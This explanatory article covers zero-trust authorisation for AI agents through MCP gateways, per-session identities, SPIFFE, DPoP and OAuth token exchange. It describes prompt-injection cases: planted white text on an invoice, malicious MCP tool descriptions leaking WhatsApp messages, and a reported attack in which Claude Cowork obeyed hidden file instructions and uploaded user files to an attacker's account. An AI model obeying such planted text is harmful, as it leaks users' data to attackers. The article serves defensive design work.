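# Zero-trust authorisation for AI agents with session identities and Model Context Protocol gateways

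## AI agents, their tools and the zero-trust principle

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, which are programs that read files, query databases, send messages or run code. Authorisation determines what a person or program may do. Zero-trust authorisation applies to agents a principle that security engineers first developed for company networks. Under this principle, where a request comes from is no reason to trust it, so each request needs its own check. One design gives every agent session (one run of an agent on one task or conversation) its own cryptographic identity and sends the session's requests through a gateway, a program that can allow, refuse, alter and record them. Engineers disagree about whether a gateway is the right place for the check, and about how much any check can achieve once somebody has tricked the agent.

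### From text to action

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer writes a program that adds a description of each available tool to the model's input, next to the user's request. If the model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model outputs a plain answer. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* describes this as the model proposing an operation and application code performing the calls it accepts. Nothing outside the model changes until that code runs, so the natural place to refuse a call is between proposal and execution.

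In a hypothetical example, Ruth, who works in a company's accounts department, asks its AI assistant to check November's invoices against the list of approved suppliers and email a summary to her colleague Tom. The assistant can reach the document store that holds the invoices, the database that holds the supplier list with bank details, and the company's mail system. The task requires only read access to about forty invoices and the supplier list, and permission to send one message to Tom. But the document store also holds contracts and personnel letters, the database accepts changes as well as queries, and the mail system will deliver to any address.

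The assistant reaches all three through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol's three roles. The host is the application the user sees, here the assistant. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The client is a component inside the host that handles traffic with a server. The host creates one client per server, so Ruth's assistant has three. A server may run on the user's own machine, where the host starts it as a subprocess, or elsewhere on the network, where it needs the same protection as any other web application.

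Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server should not see the whole conversation or the other servers, and the host should control whatever passes between them. But the model's input contains results from all three servers, and the model can copy any of that text into the arguments of its next call. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a client which shares information freely can leak data from one server to another in this way.

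The client mainly sends two kinds of request. The first is `tools/list`, and the server answers with the name, description and expected arguments of each tool it offers. The host passes these to the model. Suppose the document server lists tools for searching, reading and deleting documents. When the model calls the reading tool with an invoice's identifier, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool name and identifier. The server fetches the invoice from the document store, using whatever credential it holds there, and returns the text, which goes into the model's next input. In Ruth's task, the agent repeats this cycle about forty times, then turns to the supplier database, and finishes with a `tools/call` to the mail server.

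The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a version of the standard on 28 July in which each of these requests is self-contained. Earlier versions opened with a handshake, after which a server could issue a session identifier for the client to repeat on every later request, but the project removed both. Each request now carries the protocol version and a description of the client. It also states the method and tool name in its HTTP headers, so a gateway can allow or deny the request without reading the body. According to the project's preview of the release, servers must reject a request whose headers and body do not match. Otherwise, an attacker could show the gateway one tool name and the server another.

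This leaves a gap in authorisation. In the project's sample request, the client describes itself only by a name, "my-app", and a version number. The client writes this label itself, and the label refers to an application, so it does not identify Ruth or this run of the assistant to the document server. MCP has no concept of an agent session, so the company's own systems have to define and prove one. The protocol also does not guarantee that a person reviews the agent's actions beforehand. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but the recommendation is not binding, and different hosts follow it differently.

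### One key for every run

Most developers who connect an agent to a service begin with an API key, a secret string that the service accepts in place of a login. They create it once, store it in a configuration file, and let every run of the agent use it. Others create and share a service account, a user account that belongs to a program. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concede in *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Developers also use keys because the better option is often unavailable. The OAuth standard lets a user grant an application a limited, expiring token, but many of the services that people want to connect do not support it, as the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025).

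The document store's log shows that someone used the assistant's shared key to open an invoice at 10:02, but not whether the request came from Ruth or one of the two hundred other people who use the assistant. The log also cannot link the opened invoice to Ruth's invoice check, because the store received no information about that check. Ruth limited her request to November, but the key has no such limit and opens the personnel letters just as readily. If something goes wrong, the administrator's only quick remedy is to cancel the key, which stops every other run in the company.

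Rough evidence suggests that many MCP servers rely on static credentials or require none at all. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers some 5,200 open-source servers, which a language model classified from their README files. About 53% relied on static keys or tokens to reach the services behind them, and 8.5% used OAuth. The exact shares deserve little weight, because the model could not classify another 26% and Skverer's company, Astrix, sells tools for managing such credentials. Zhou and colleagues examined the credentials that clients must show to servers. Of the 7,973 live remote servers they found through internet search engines, 40.55% required no credential, 29.00% required a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a larger share without OAuth, at 380 of 414 internet-facing servers. The two samples differ, and neither covers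 the servers that companies keep inside their own networks.

Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues opened at random were tests or demonstrations. But one was a customer database, meant for internal use, that let anyone who connected retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security staff. In 43% of the organisations, agents worked through shared service accounts, in 31% they worked under a human user's identity, and 68% could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026), by engineers at the software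 company Red Hat, has no survey data but describes deployments with similar problems. Agents log in with a fixed secret and obtain tokens that contain no information about the user, and the tools behind them sometimes share one API token with broad permissions.

### Zero trust

The alternative comes from network security. Companies used to defend a perimeter: a firewall kept strangers out, and whoever was inside could reach most things. An attacker who got past the firewall could then move from system to system with little to stop him. In 2004 an industry group, the Jericho Forum, popularised the case against relying on location in this way, and John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research company Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust". The standard statement is NIST's Special Publication 800-207, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*. They define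 zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request and with the least privilege, on a network that the defender assumes an attacker has already entered. They give seven tenets, which in brief are these:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The enterprise secures all communication, whichever network carries it.
3. The enterprise grants access to each resource per session, with the least privilege that the task needs, and access to one resource brings no access to another.
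4. A dynamic policy determines access, taking in the identity of the requester, the state of its software and device, and where useful its behaviour or the time of day.
5. The enterprise monitors the security of all its assets and trusts none of them inherently.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation come before access, and they recur while access lasts.
7. The enterprise collects what it can about assets, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policy.

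The zero-trust requirement that a shared API key violates most plainly is per-session, least-privilege access under a policy that can change its decisions. Applied to Ruth's request, this requirement would give this run of the assistant read access to November's invoices and the supplier list, and permission to send one message to Tom. All of this access would end once the summary was sent. A dynamic policy could also refuse access during the run if the assistant began opening personnel letters, even if the key could technically open them.

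Applying this raises two difficulties. The first is one of terminology. Rose and colleagues define a session as a connection between a requester and one resource, so a single agent session like Ruth's contains at least three of theirs. The second, which is harder, is that least privilege depends on somebody knowing in advance what the task needs. An invoice may name a supplier that is missing from the list, and a careful agent might then check last year's list for a change of name, a step nobody had foreseen. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), in which the US government's cybersecurity engineers seek public advice, includes the question of how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

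Rose and colleagues split the checking between two components. The policy decision point decides whether a request may proceed. It consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sets up or shuts down the connection accordingly. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and carries out the decision. They call everything beyond the enforcement point an implicit trust zone and compare it to the gate area of an airport, where all passengers are considered safe because they have passed one security check. The check can't control what happens afterwards in the terminal. They therefore want the enforcement point as close to the resource as possible and the zone behind it as small as possible. With a gateway in front of Ruth's three MCP servers, the zone would include the servers and any broad key that the document server still holds for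 the document store.

Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach, and NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of a later practice guide, describes zero trust as a set of concepts and principles that nobody can formally comply with. Because zero trust is not a specification, a product's "zero trust" label is little guide to where it makes its checks or what it examines.

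### Signatures, tokens and tricked programs

A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a message and whether someone has altered it. The issuer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The issuer computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then run a test on the message and signature that succeeds only if the signature came from that private key and that exact message. Suppose a company server signs the statement "this is session 8841, working for Ruth, valid until 11:00". The document store can verify it without contacting the server, and changing 11:00 to 12:00 would make the test fail. The signature shows that the holder of the key issued the statement, but it doesn't show whether the statement is true or who is presenting it now.

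A bearer token is a credential that works for whoever holds it, and an API key behaves the same way. Fisher and Galluzzo observe that such keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. A short lifetime limits the damage, as does restricting the token to one service, called its audience. A proof-of-possession token also requires the holder to show, with a fresh signature, that it has a particular private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. This proof does not protect against an agent that holds the key legitimately but has been misled.

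Prompt injection is the usual way to mislead an agent. Someone plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if the user had written it. The attack works because a language model receives Ruth's request and the contents of forty invoices as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating instructions from data. A fraudulent supplier might add a line in white text at the foot of an invoice, telling the agent to email the full supplier list to an outside address. The planted text can also be in a tool's description. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp. Instructions hidden in the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one later.

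A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in that directory. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data was lost. UT Austin's lecture slides on the case, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, attribute the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the system and the user, and to an access check that passed.

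Ruth's agent would be one if it obeyed the white text. Its session identity would be genuine, its token would be unexpired, and it would have every right to read the supplier list. In *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), a guide that otherwise recommends the approach, Anthropic acknowledges that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". Whether a zero-trust design can do better depends on how narrow the permissions are and what information the decision point has besides identity.

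### The competing views

Engineers have proposed several answers, and not all of them start from the request. Some favour session identities and a gateway, a component outside the model that checks every tool call against the identity and purpose of the run that made it. Others would have each service make its own check, so that the document store, the supplier database and the mail system need not rely on an upstream gateway. Those who put confinement first would run the agent in an environment that can reach only what the task needs, and would above all use egress control, which limits where data may go out. Another group would tie authority to a verified human instruction, so that an email to an outside address fails unless Ruth demonstrably asked for it. Advocates of information-flow control would track the data itself, so that rules set on the supplier list stay attached to the bank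 details in any message, file or tool call where the agent puts them.

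## Giving each agent session an identity it can prove

A policy can limit Ruth's run of the assistant to November's invoices only if the systems it calls can tell that run from every other run. A company could use a single identity for all its software, or one for the accounts assistant as a product. Both take much less work than creating a new identity for every request, so the session-level design needs a good justification.

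### The case for one identity per run

Many companies use Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs in isolated containers. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from the software company Solo.io, explains that each program there usually starts under a service account, and a certificate authority issues a certificate for that account. If an administrator runs four copies of a program, all four get the same identity. This does little harm with an ordinary web service, whose copies behave alike, but copies of an agent behave differently because each works from its own conversation. The post imagines a trading agent that starts buying cryptocurrency at three in the morning, within its permissions and with valid keys, while three other copies running the same code behave differently. All four appear in the log under one name, so an auditor can't tell which of them made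 the trades.

Adding the user's name to the log helps, but it doesn't show which run made a request. Suppose Ruth has two runs open, an invoice check and a contract summary, and the invoice with the white text hijacks the invoice check. A log entry for "Ruth, through the accounts assistant" could refer to either run. If each run has its own identity, an investigator can pick out every request the invoice check made, and the administrator can cancel that run without stopping the contract summary. Cancelling Ruth's access would stop both runs, and cancelling the assistant's access would stop two hundred people from using it.

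Session identities also limit the damage from a stolen credential. Someone who copies one run's credential can reach only what that run could reach, and only until the credential expires or somebody cancels it. This benefit depends on each run having narrow access. If two hundred session identities could each open the whole document store, the company would have better logs but hardly any better protection. Separate identities make narrow access possible, because a policy can treat two runs differently only if their identities differ.

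The Solo.io post ends with a problem for its own proposal, which is how to write rules for identities that do not exist until a run begins. One workable answer is to write the rules for the agent and use the session's identity for logging and cancelling. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration system with agent-level rules. Its policy lists which departments' documents an agent called `summarizer-hr` may read, and an agent that is not listed can read nothing. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, plans to link each running instance's identity to a stable identity for the agent, so that one policy covers all instances and an administrator can still revoke a single one.

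That keeps the number of rules small, but it does not restrict Ruth's run to November. A person or program still has to turn her request into a list of permissions. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access, and treat the method as out of scope. Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor in September 2026, so the details may still change.

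### Three meanings of "session"

Engineers use the word "session" for at least three things here, which begin and end at different times. A NIST session covers access to a single resource. An MCP session, which existed until July 2026, linked one client to one server. An agent session lasts from Ruth's request until the assistant has finished, and covers everything the assistant does at all three servers.

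MCP's session did the least for security. Vaswani explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) that a server used the old session identifier to look up what it had stored about a client. Requests therefore had to keep reaching the same copy of the server, or the copies had to share a store. The identifier did not establish who the client was. The NSA noted in May 2026 that MCP does not define how to associate a session with an identity and leaves this to whoever builds the system. It also warned that an attacker who hijacked a session could impersonate the legitimate client undetected.

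When the maintainers removed the session identifier two months later, the main benefit they described was that any copy of a server can now answer any request behind an ordinary load balancer. The change removed no credentials, because API keys and OAuth tokens already travelled in a header of each request. But the server no longer keeps a protocol session to which it could attach an identity, so each request has to carry its own proof of identity. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the standard that covers access, requires clients that use it to include a token in every HTTP request, even when they have just sent one to the same server.

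The requirement has two large gaps. Authorisation as a whole is optional in MCP, and the specification covers only servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that the host starts as a subprocess on the user's machine should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a key in a configuration file. A company that wants session identities for such servers has to arrange them itself.

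Now that the protocol session is gone, a server that needs to keep track of something between calls returns a handle, such as a shopping basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. The protocol's maintainers like this pattern because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. That visibility also makes the handle a poor secret. If the document server creates a handle for Ruth's search and it turns up in somebody else's run, the server can detect the misuse only from the identity in the token. The maintainers faced a similar problem with a method that listed running tasks. They dropped it because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to limit the list to the caller's own tasks.

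### From an unknown process to a signed identity

In workload attestation, the platform that runs a new program inspects it from outside and certifies what it finds. Giving the program a secret at startup instead would only move the problem, since something would have to store and guard that secret.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is the best-known standard for identities of this kind, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://company.example/accounts-assistant`. The first part names the trust domain, the set of systems that accept the same signing authority. The rest names the program. The program proves its identity with a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID). This can be an X.509 certificate, the kind of signed file websites use to prove their names, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short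 piece of signed structured text.

SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs the SVIDs, and a small background program on each machine. SPIRE's documentation calls the background program an agent, although it has nothing to do with AI; "daemon" is less confusing. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, issuing an X.509 certificate works like this:

1. An administrator registers the identity with the server. The entry pairs a SPIFFE identity with selectors, which are the properties a program must have to receive it, such as the operating-system account it runs under or its Kubernetes service account.
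2. The daemon starts and proves which machine it is on. On a rented Amazon machine, it presents an identity document that Amazon supplies, and the server checks the document with Amazon. The server then issues the daemon a certificate of its own.
3. The daemon fetches the entries that apply to its machine, asks the server to sign a certificate for each, and keeps the results ready.
4. The AI agent's program starts and asks the daemon for an identity over a connection that exists only within the machine. It presents no password and no key.
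5. The daemon asks the operating system which process is calling, and collects that process's properties from the operating system and, where relevant, from Kubernetes.
6. The daemon compares these properties with the selectors and hands over the certificate for the matching entry.

The security of the scheme depends on the fifth step. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that the daemon's interface has no authentication by design, which is why the daemon and the programs it serves must be on the same host. Any process on that host can request a credential, but what it receives depends on what the operating system reports about it, not on what it claims about itself. By contrast, an MCP client writes its own name, such as "my-app", into its requests. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the available standards, explains that a rogue process on the same machine cannot get another program's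 credential just by asking for it, because its account, service account or container image will not match.

The selectors are too coarse for session identities, though. Two hundred runs of the accounts assistant use the same container image and service account, so SPIRE would give them all the same identity. A company can avoid this by starting each run in its own container and registering an entry that only that container matches. The Solo.io post proposes per-instance identities like these, with an instance number at the end of the path. Alternatively, the company can keep the assistant as one long-running service with one certificate and have the platform sign a separate token for each run.

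Red Hat's demonstration system divides identity in the second way. A certificate, valid for an hour and renewed automatically, proves which service is calling, and a token inside the request names the user and the agent. Red Hat decided against SPIFFE certificates for individual users because SPIRE manages long-lived programs that register when somebody deploys them, while users log in and out all day. Agent runs start and end even more often. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft from Anthropic, applies a similar idea to platforms that host many agent instances for each customer. The platform gives every agent an opaque identifier and signs a token containing it. It never reassigns an identifier, because a permission meant for an old agent could then pass to a new one. Once the customer's authorisation server trusts the platform's signing key, it needs no further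 set-up for new agents.

With a container per run, the operating system can identify which run is making a request, whereas with a token per run, the document server has to trust the platform's statement that session 8841 made the call. If a platform bug mixed up two runs, the signatures would still verify, and the log would attribute the call to the wrong run.

Neither approach works easily outside the company's own systems. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) explains that SPIRE can attest to a program only with knowledge and control of the infrastructure it runs on, whereas people want agents to work across organisations. If Ruth's assistant had to check an invoice on a supplier's portal, the supplier would have no reason to accept a certificate from her company's SPIRE server unless the two companies had arranged it. The evidence is better within one organisation, where *AI Identity*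 reports that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, OAuth and related IETF standards together in production. This shows that the combination works at scale, but not that it stops attacks.

SPIFFE also covers only authentication. Once the session has proved who it is, it still needs permission, which in MCP usually means an OAuth access token for each server. *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a program can present an SVID instead of a stored client secret to an authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens. Ruth's session could then obtain three tokens, for documents, suppliers and mail, without any permanent secret on the machine.

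### What the token contains

Decoded, the session's token for the document server might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/accounts-assistant",
  "aud": "https://documents.company.example/mcp",
  "exp": 1796292900,
  "agent_session": "8841"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authority that signed the token. The document server keeps a list of trusted issuers, finds this one's public key and checks the signature. The subject (`sub`) is the program the token identifies. The audience (`aud`) is the document server. The expiry (`exp`) is a count of seconds since the start of 1970, and this one is 10:15 UTC on 3 December 2026. The token does not name Ruth. Engineers disagree about whether her name should go in the subject field or in an actor chain, the signed list of the person and agents through which a request has passed.

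The JWT standard defines the first four field names but has none for identifying one run of an agent, so `agent_session` is an invented name. Another company might put the session at the end of the subject field instead. A service that does not recognise `agent_session` will normally ignore it, so the company can make its own gateway and document server record session 8841 but can't expect an outside service to do so.

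The audience field is the main protection against a dishonest server. Ruth's assistant must send its token to every server it calls, so a compromised mail server could collect tokens and try them on the document store. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) accept that audience limits can prevent this, but report that many deployments have found them too cumbersome to use. The MCP specification still requires them. A client must name the intended server whenever it requests a token, and a server must reject tokens meant for other recipients and must not pass them on.

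An MCP client also deals with many servers, which may use different authorisation servers. An attacker who controls one authorisation server can try to get the client to send it a login code issued by another. To counter this, the July 2026 version has the client record which issuer it expects before it sends the user to log in. If the response names an issuer, the client must check that it exactly matches the recorded one before sending the code anywhere.

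A token usually also lists permissions, called scopes, which tend to accumulate. When a server refuses a call because a permission is missing, the MCP specification directs the client to request a new token with the missing permission and all those it requested before. This saves the user from repeated prompts, but a client that keeps one authorisation for months gathers permissions from every task it has done. If each session is authorised separately, the client starts each one without the permissions it gathered before.

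### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The token above is a bearer token, and so is a SPIFFE identity in JWT form. Mutual TLS and DPoP can add proof of possession.

Mutual TLS works at the level of the connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and in everyday use only the website proves its identity. In mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate and signs data from the current exchange with its private key. A thief who has the certificate but not the key cannot produce that signature. An authorisation server can tie an access token to the client's certificate, so that the token works only over a connection the client has authenticated with that certificate.

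DPoP, the method of Fett and colleagues, works inside each web request. The client generates a pair of keys and proves that it holds the private one when it asks for a token. The authorisation server binds the token to the public key. The client then attaches a newly signed proof to every request, containing the request's HTTP method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its text. The receiving server checks the signature, checks that the token is bound to the key that made it, and compares the other fields with the request. The unique number lets the server refuse a proof that it has already seen.

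| What the attacker has | Bearer token | Token tied to a key, by mutual TLS or DPoP |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token, found in a log | Works at its audience until it expires | Fails |
| A dishonest server that received the token | Works at any other service that accepts it | Fails |
| Code running in the client, with use of the key | Works | Works |
| Planted text that the agent obeys | Works | Works |

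A gateway complicates both methods. Kasselman and colleagues warn that proxies and gateways commonly end one TLS connection and open another, which breaks the chain of identity. The document server would receive the gateway's certificate and would have to rely on the gateway to identify the calling session. A DPoP proof made for the gateway's address would also fail at the document server, because the addresses would differ.

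DPoP has another weakness when used with MCP. The proof covers a request's method and address, but not its body or most of its headers. An MCP client sends all its tool calls to a server by the same method and to the same address, so a proof for reading an invoice looks just like a proof for deleting one. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to protect the rest of the message, but TLS ends at the gateway. Kasselman and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, HTTP message signatures, in which the client's signature also covers a digest of the content, so the document server could detect any change made on the way. A gateway that legitimately alters requests, for instance to remove a bank account number, would break the signature. A company therefore has to choose between client signatures and such alterations, or let the gateway sign the altered request itself.

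The last two rows of the table show the more serious limit, since proof of possession protects only against copying. Fett and colleagues discuss the web version of the problem, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run inside a browser application. Even if the code cannot extract the application's key, it can use the key to sign anything. They conclude that a token mechanism probably has no feasible defence against this, and they declare it out of scope. The attacker might also sign proofs with future times and take them away to use later, which a server can prevent by requiring each proof to include a recent value that the server chose.

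An agent misled by planted text is in a similar position, except that the attacker needs no code. The model outputs a call to email the supplier list, and the client signs it as it signs every other call. Kasselman and colleagues rightly require that the model never have access to the agent's credentials, which prevents it from revealing them. But the model can still get a request signed without seeing the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) makes the related criticism that workload and session identities do not authenticate each tool call, and proposes checking every call against the person who last authorised the session.

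### How much a short lifetime is worth

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. If the thief copies the token at a random moment during its lifetime *L*, the copy stays valid for another *L*/2 on average. That is 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token and 45 days for a 90-day key, which is 8,640 times as long.

The ratio overstates the benefit of a short token lifetime, because software works quickly. At one call a second, a thief can make 450 calls in 7.5 minutes, about eleven times as many as Ruth's assistant needs to read forty invoices. The thief with the 90-day key could make nearly 3.9 million. If the target is a supplier list that the database returns in a single call, either thief can take all of it. A short lifetime therefore protects well against slow or bulk theft but poorly against an attacker who knows what to take. Narrow permissions and a limit on the number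 of calls are needed to address the remaining risk.

A thief who watches a log as the system writes it can use each 15-minute token almost from the start and gets about 900 calls, while one who finds the log later usually gets nothing. If the system logs a token on issue and the thief opens the log at a random time in the next 24 hours, the chance that the token still works is about 1%. A 90-day key from the same log would almost certainly work. Because developers often leave credentials in log and configuration files, this difference is probably the strongest practical argument for short lifetimes.

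The calculation also assumes that the thief cannot renew the token. OAuth servers may issue a refresh token, which a client trades for new access tokens. Anyone who steals it can keep getting access tokens after the 15 minutes are over. The MCP specification tells clients to keep refresh tokens confidential and lets the authorisation server decide whether to issue them. DPoP can also bind refresh tokens to a key. An attacker who controls the agent's program does not need a refresh token, because the daemon will keep supplying that program with new certificates as long as its properties match.

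A short lifetime also limits how long a cancelled session can keep working. A document server that checks only the token itself cannot tell that an administrator cancelled session 8841 a minute ago, so it will accept the token until the token expires. Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, and for many companies a delay of up to 15 minutes may be acceptable. Where it isn't, a gateway or server must check each request against a list of cancelled sessions. The NSA noted that MCP does not specify how systems should renew or revoke tokens, or prevent their reuse, and recommended that each message carry an expiry time and protection against replay.

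Very short runs have the opposite problem. *AI Identity* notes that many agents start and finish faster than a conventional session lasts. If an agent completes one call in 20 seconds, its 15-minute token still works for another 14 minutes and 40 seconds. The platform therefore has to end the identity when the run ends, even if the token has not expired.

### Agyn and Claude Cowork

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that ties identity to the run in this way. When a user sends a message in a conversation, an orchestrator program requests a new X.509 identity and starts a container group for that user and task. The agent proves its identity in a mutual TLS handshake before any application code runs. A gateway reads the identity from the handshake and passes it along with the request, so every later service can identify the calling agent. The platform's policies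 limit which services each agent can reach. The agent and each MCP server run in separate containers. The platform places a secret only in the container that needs it, normally the MCP server's, and never in the one that drives the model.

An active agent signals every ten seconds that it is still working. By default, after five minutes of idleness, the orchestrator stops the containers and deletes the identity. The conversation and its files remain, and the next message starts a new instance with a new identity. If Ruth stops for lunch halfway through the invoice check and then resumes, her one agent session has two cryptographic identities, and an investigator needs the conversation's identifier to link them. The new instance could also read any planted text that the agent saved to a file before lunch.

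Benkovich and Valkov, who work at the company behind Agyn, conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They support this with the system's design and a table comparing its features with those of four other platforms, but they report no tests in which the system was attacked. They also list unfinished work, including narrower rules on which agents may connect to each exposed service. The paper is good evidence that a platform can create and delete an identity for every run, but weaker evidence of how much this improves safety.

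Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, uses a token where Agyn uses a certificate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the arrangement. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's real one. The user's credentials stay in the real computer's keychain. The virtual machine receives a token for that session alone, with fewer permissions than the user has, and Anthropic can revoke the token without revoking the user's credentials.

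The session token can also stop an agent from uploading files to an attacker's account. An outside researcher reported an attack in which a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed this because Anthropic's service was a permitted destination. Anthropic then added a proxy inside the virtual machine that lets a request through to the service only if it carries the session's own token, so the proxy rejects the attacker's key even though it is valid. Expiry times and proof of possession would not have prevented the attack, because it didn't involve a stolen credential.

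According to Anthropic, the check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other client. The session identity is therefore useful inside the virtual machine but isn't visible beyond it. Anthropic also leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity across products or act as an extension of its user, with the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture.

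## Whether the agent acts as itself or as its user

The session token proves that run 8841 of the accounts assistant is making the request, but it does not identify Ruth, so the document server cannot apply her permissions. If the token named only Ruth, the server could apply her permissions but could not tell whether the request came from the assistant or from Ruth herself. In May 2026 Anthropic suggested combining the two identities, an approach close to what NIST recommends and what Red Hat and Uber have built.

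### The case for each identity

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant uses Ruth's identity. The host gives it the token Ruth received at login, and every service treats the assistant as Ruth. The company has already decided what she may open, and its services enforce those decisions, so nobody has to write new rules or change old services to recognise agents. The assistant also can't open anything Ruth couldn't open herself. NIST criticises the practice but accepts that running an agent under a user's local account is convenient.

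The drawback is that Ruth has far more access than the invoice check needs. She can change suppliers' bank details and write to anyone outside the company, and instructions in white text on an invoice could make the agent use that access. The log is also ambiguous. FedScoop's opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that an entry under an employee's account does not show whether the employee acted, an agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route.

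Alternatively, the assistant could have its own account and permissions, as a new employee would. The log would then show what the assistant did, an administrator could suspend it without locking Ruth out, and it could work when nobody is logged in. American and allied cybersecurity agencies recommend a distinct identity and narrow privileges for every agent, according to Enterprise Security Tech. But in a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, cited in *AI Identity*, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

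If an agent acts only as itself, its account must have access to everything any of its users needs. The assistant serves two hundred people, including the payroll clerks, so it can open personnel letters. Ruth has no right to read those letters, but if she asks the assistant for one, the document server checks only the assistant's permissions and returns it. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, and it doesn't need planted text. The model might decline, but then the company is relying on a language model to enforce its access rules.

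A token that carries both identities avoids this. It names Ruth as the person the assistant works for and the assistant as the program making the call, and the document server checks what each of them may do. The drawback is that something has to issue such tokens, and every service has to read two names instead of one.

### Token exchange

The machinery is older than AI agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, define a request in which a program presents one token to an authorisation server and receives another. They distinguish the subject, the party on whose behalf the request is made, from the actor, the party that does the work. For Ruth's invoice check, the exchange could go like this:

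1. Ruth logs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a token for her.
2. The platform that runs the assistant sends the server a request with Ruth's token as the subject token and the session's token as the actor token. It names the document server as the audience and asks for read permission.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether this assistant may act for Ruth. Her token can help here, since the standard defines an optional field, `may_act`, that lists who may do so.
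4. The authorisation server returns a new token, normally with its lifetime in seconds.

Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "ruth@company.example",
  "aud": "https://documents.company.example/mcp",
  "exp": 1796292900,
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/accounts-assistant",
    "agent_session": "8841"
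  }
}
```

The outer `sub` is the subject and `act` contains the actor, an arrangement Jones and colleagues call delegation. If the platform sends Ruth's token without an actor token, the result is impersonation: the new token still has Ruth as its subject but has no `act` field. They write that the impersonator "is indistinguishable from B in that context", where B is the user. The authorisation server can limit an impersonation token's scope and lifetime, so the agent need not get all of Ruth's access, but the log still won't identify the agent. An investigator would find `ruth@company.example` beside the 10:02 entry whether Ruth clicked on the invoice, her assistant read it, or planted text caused the assistant to read it.

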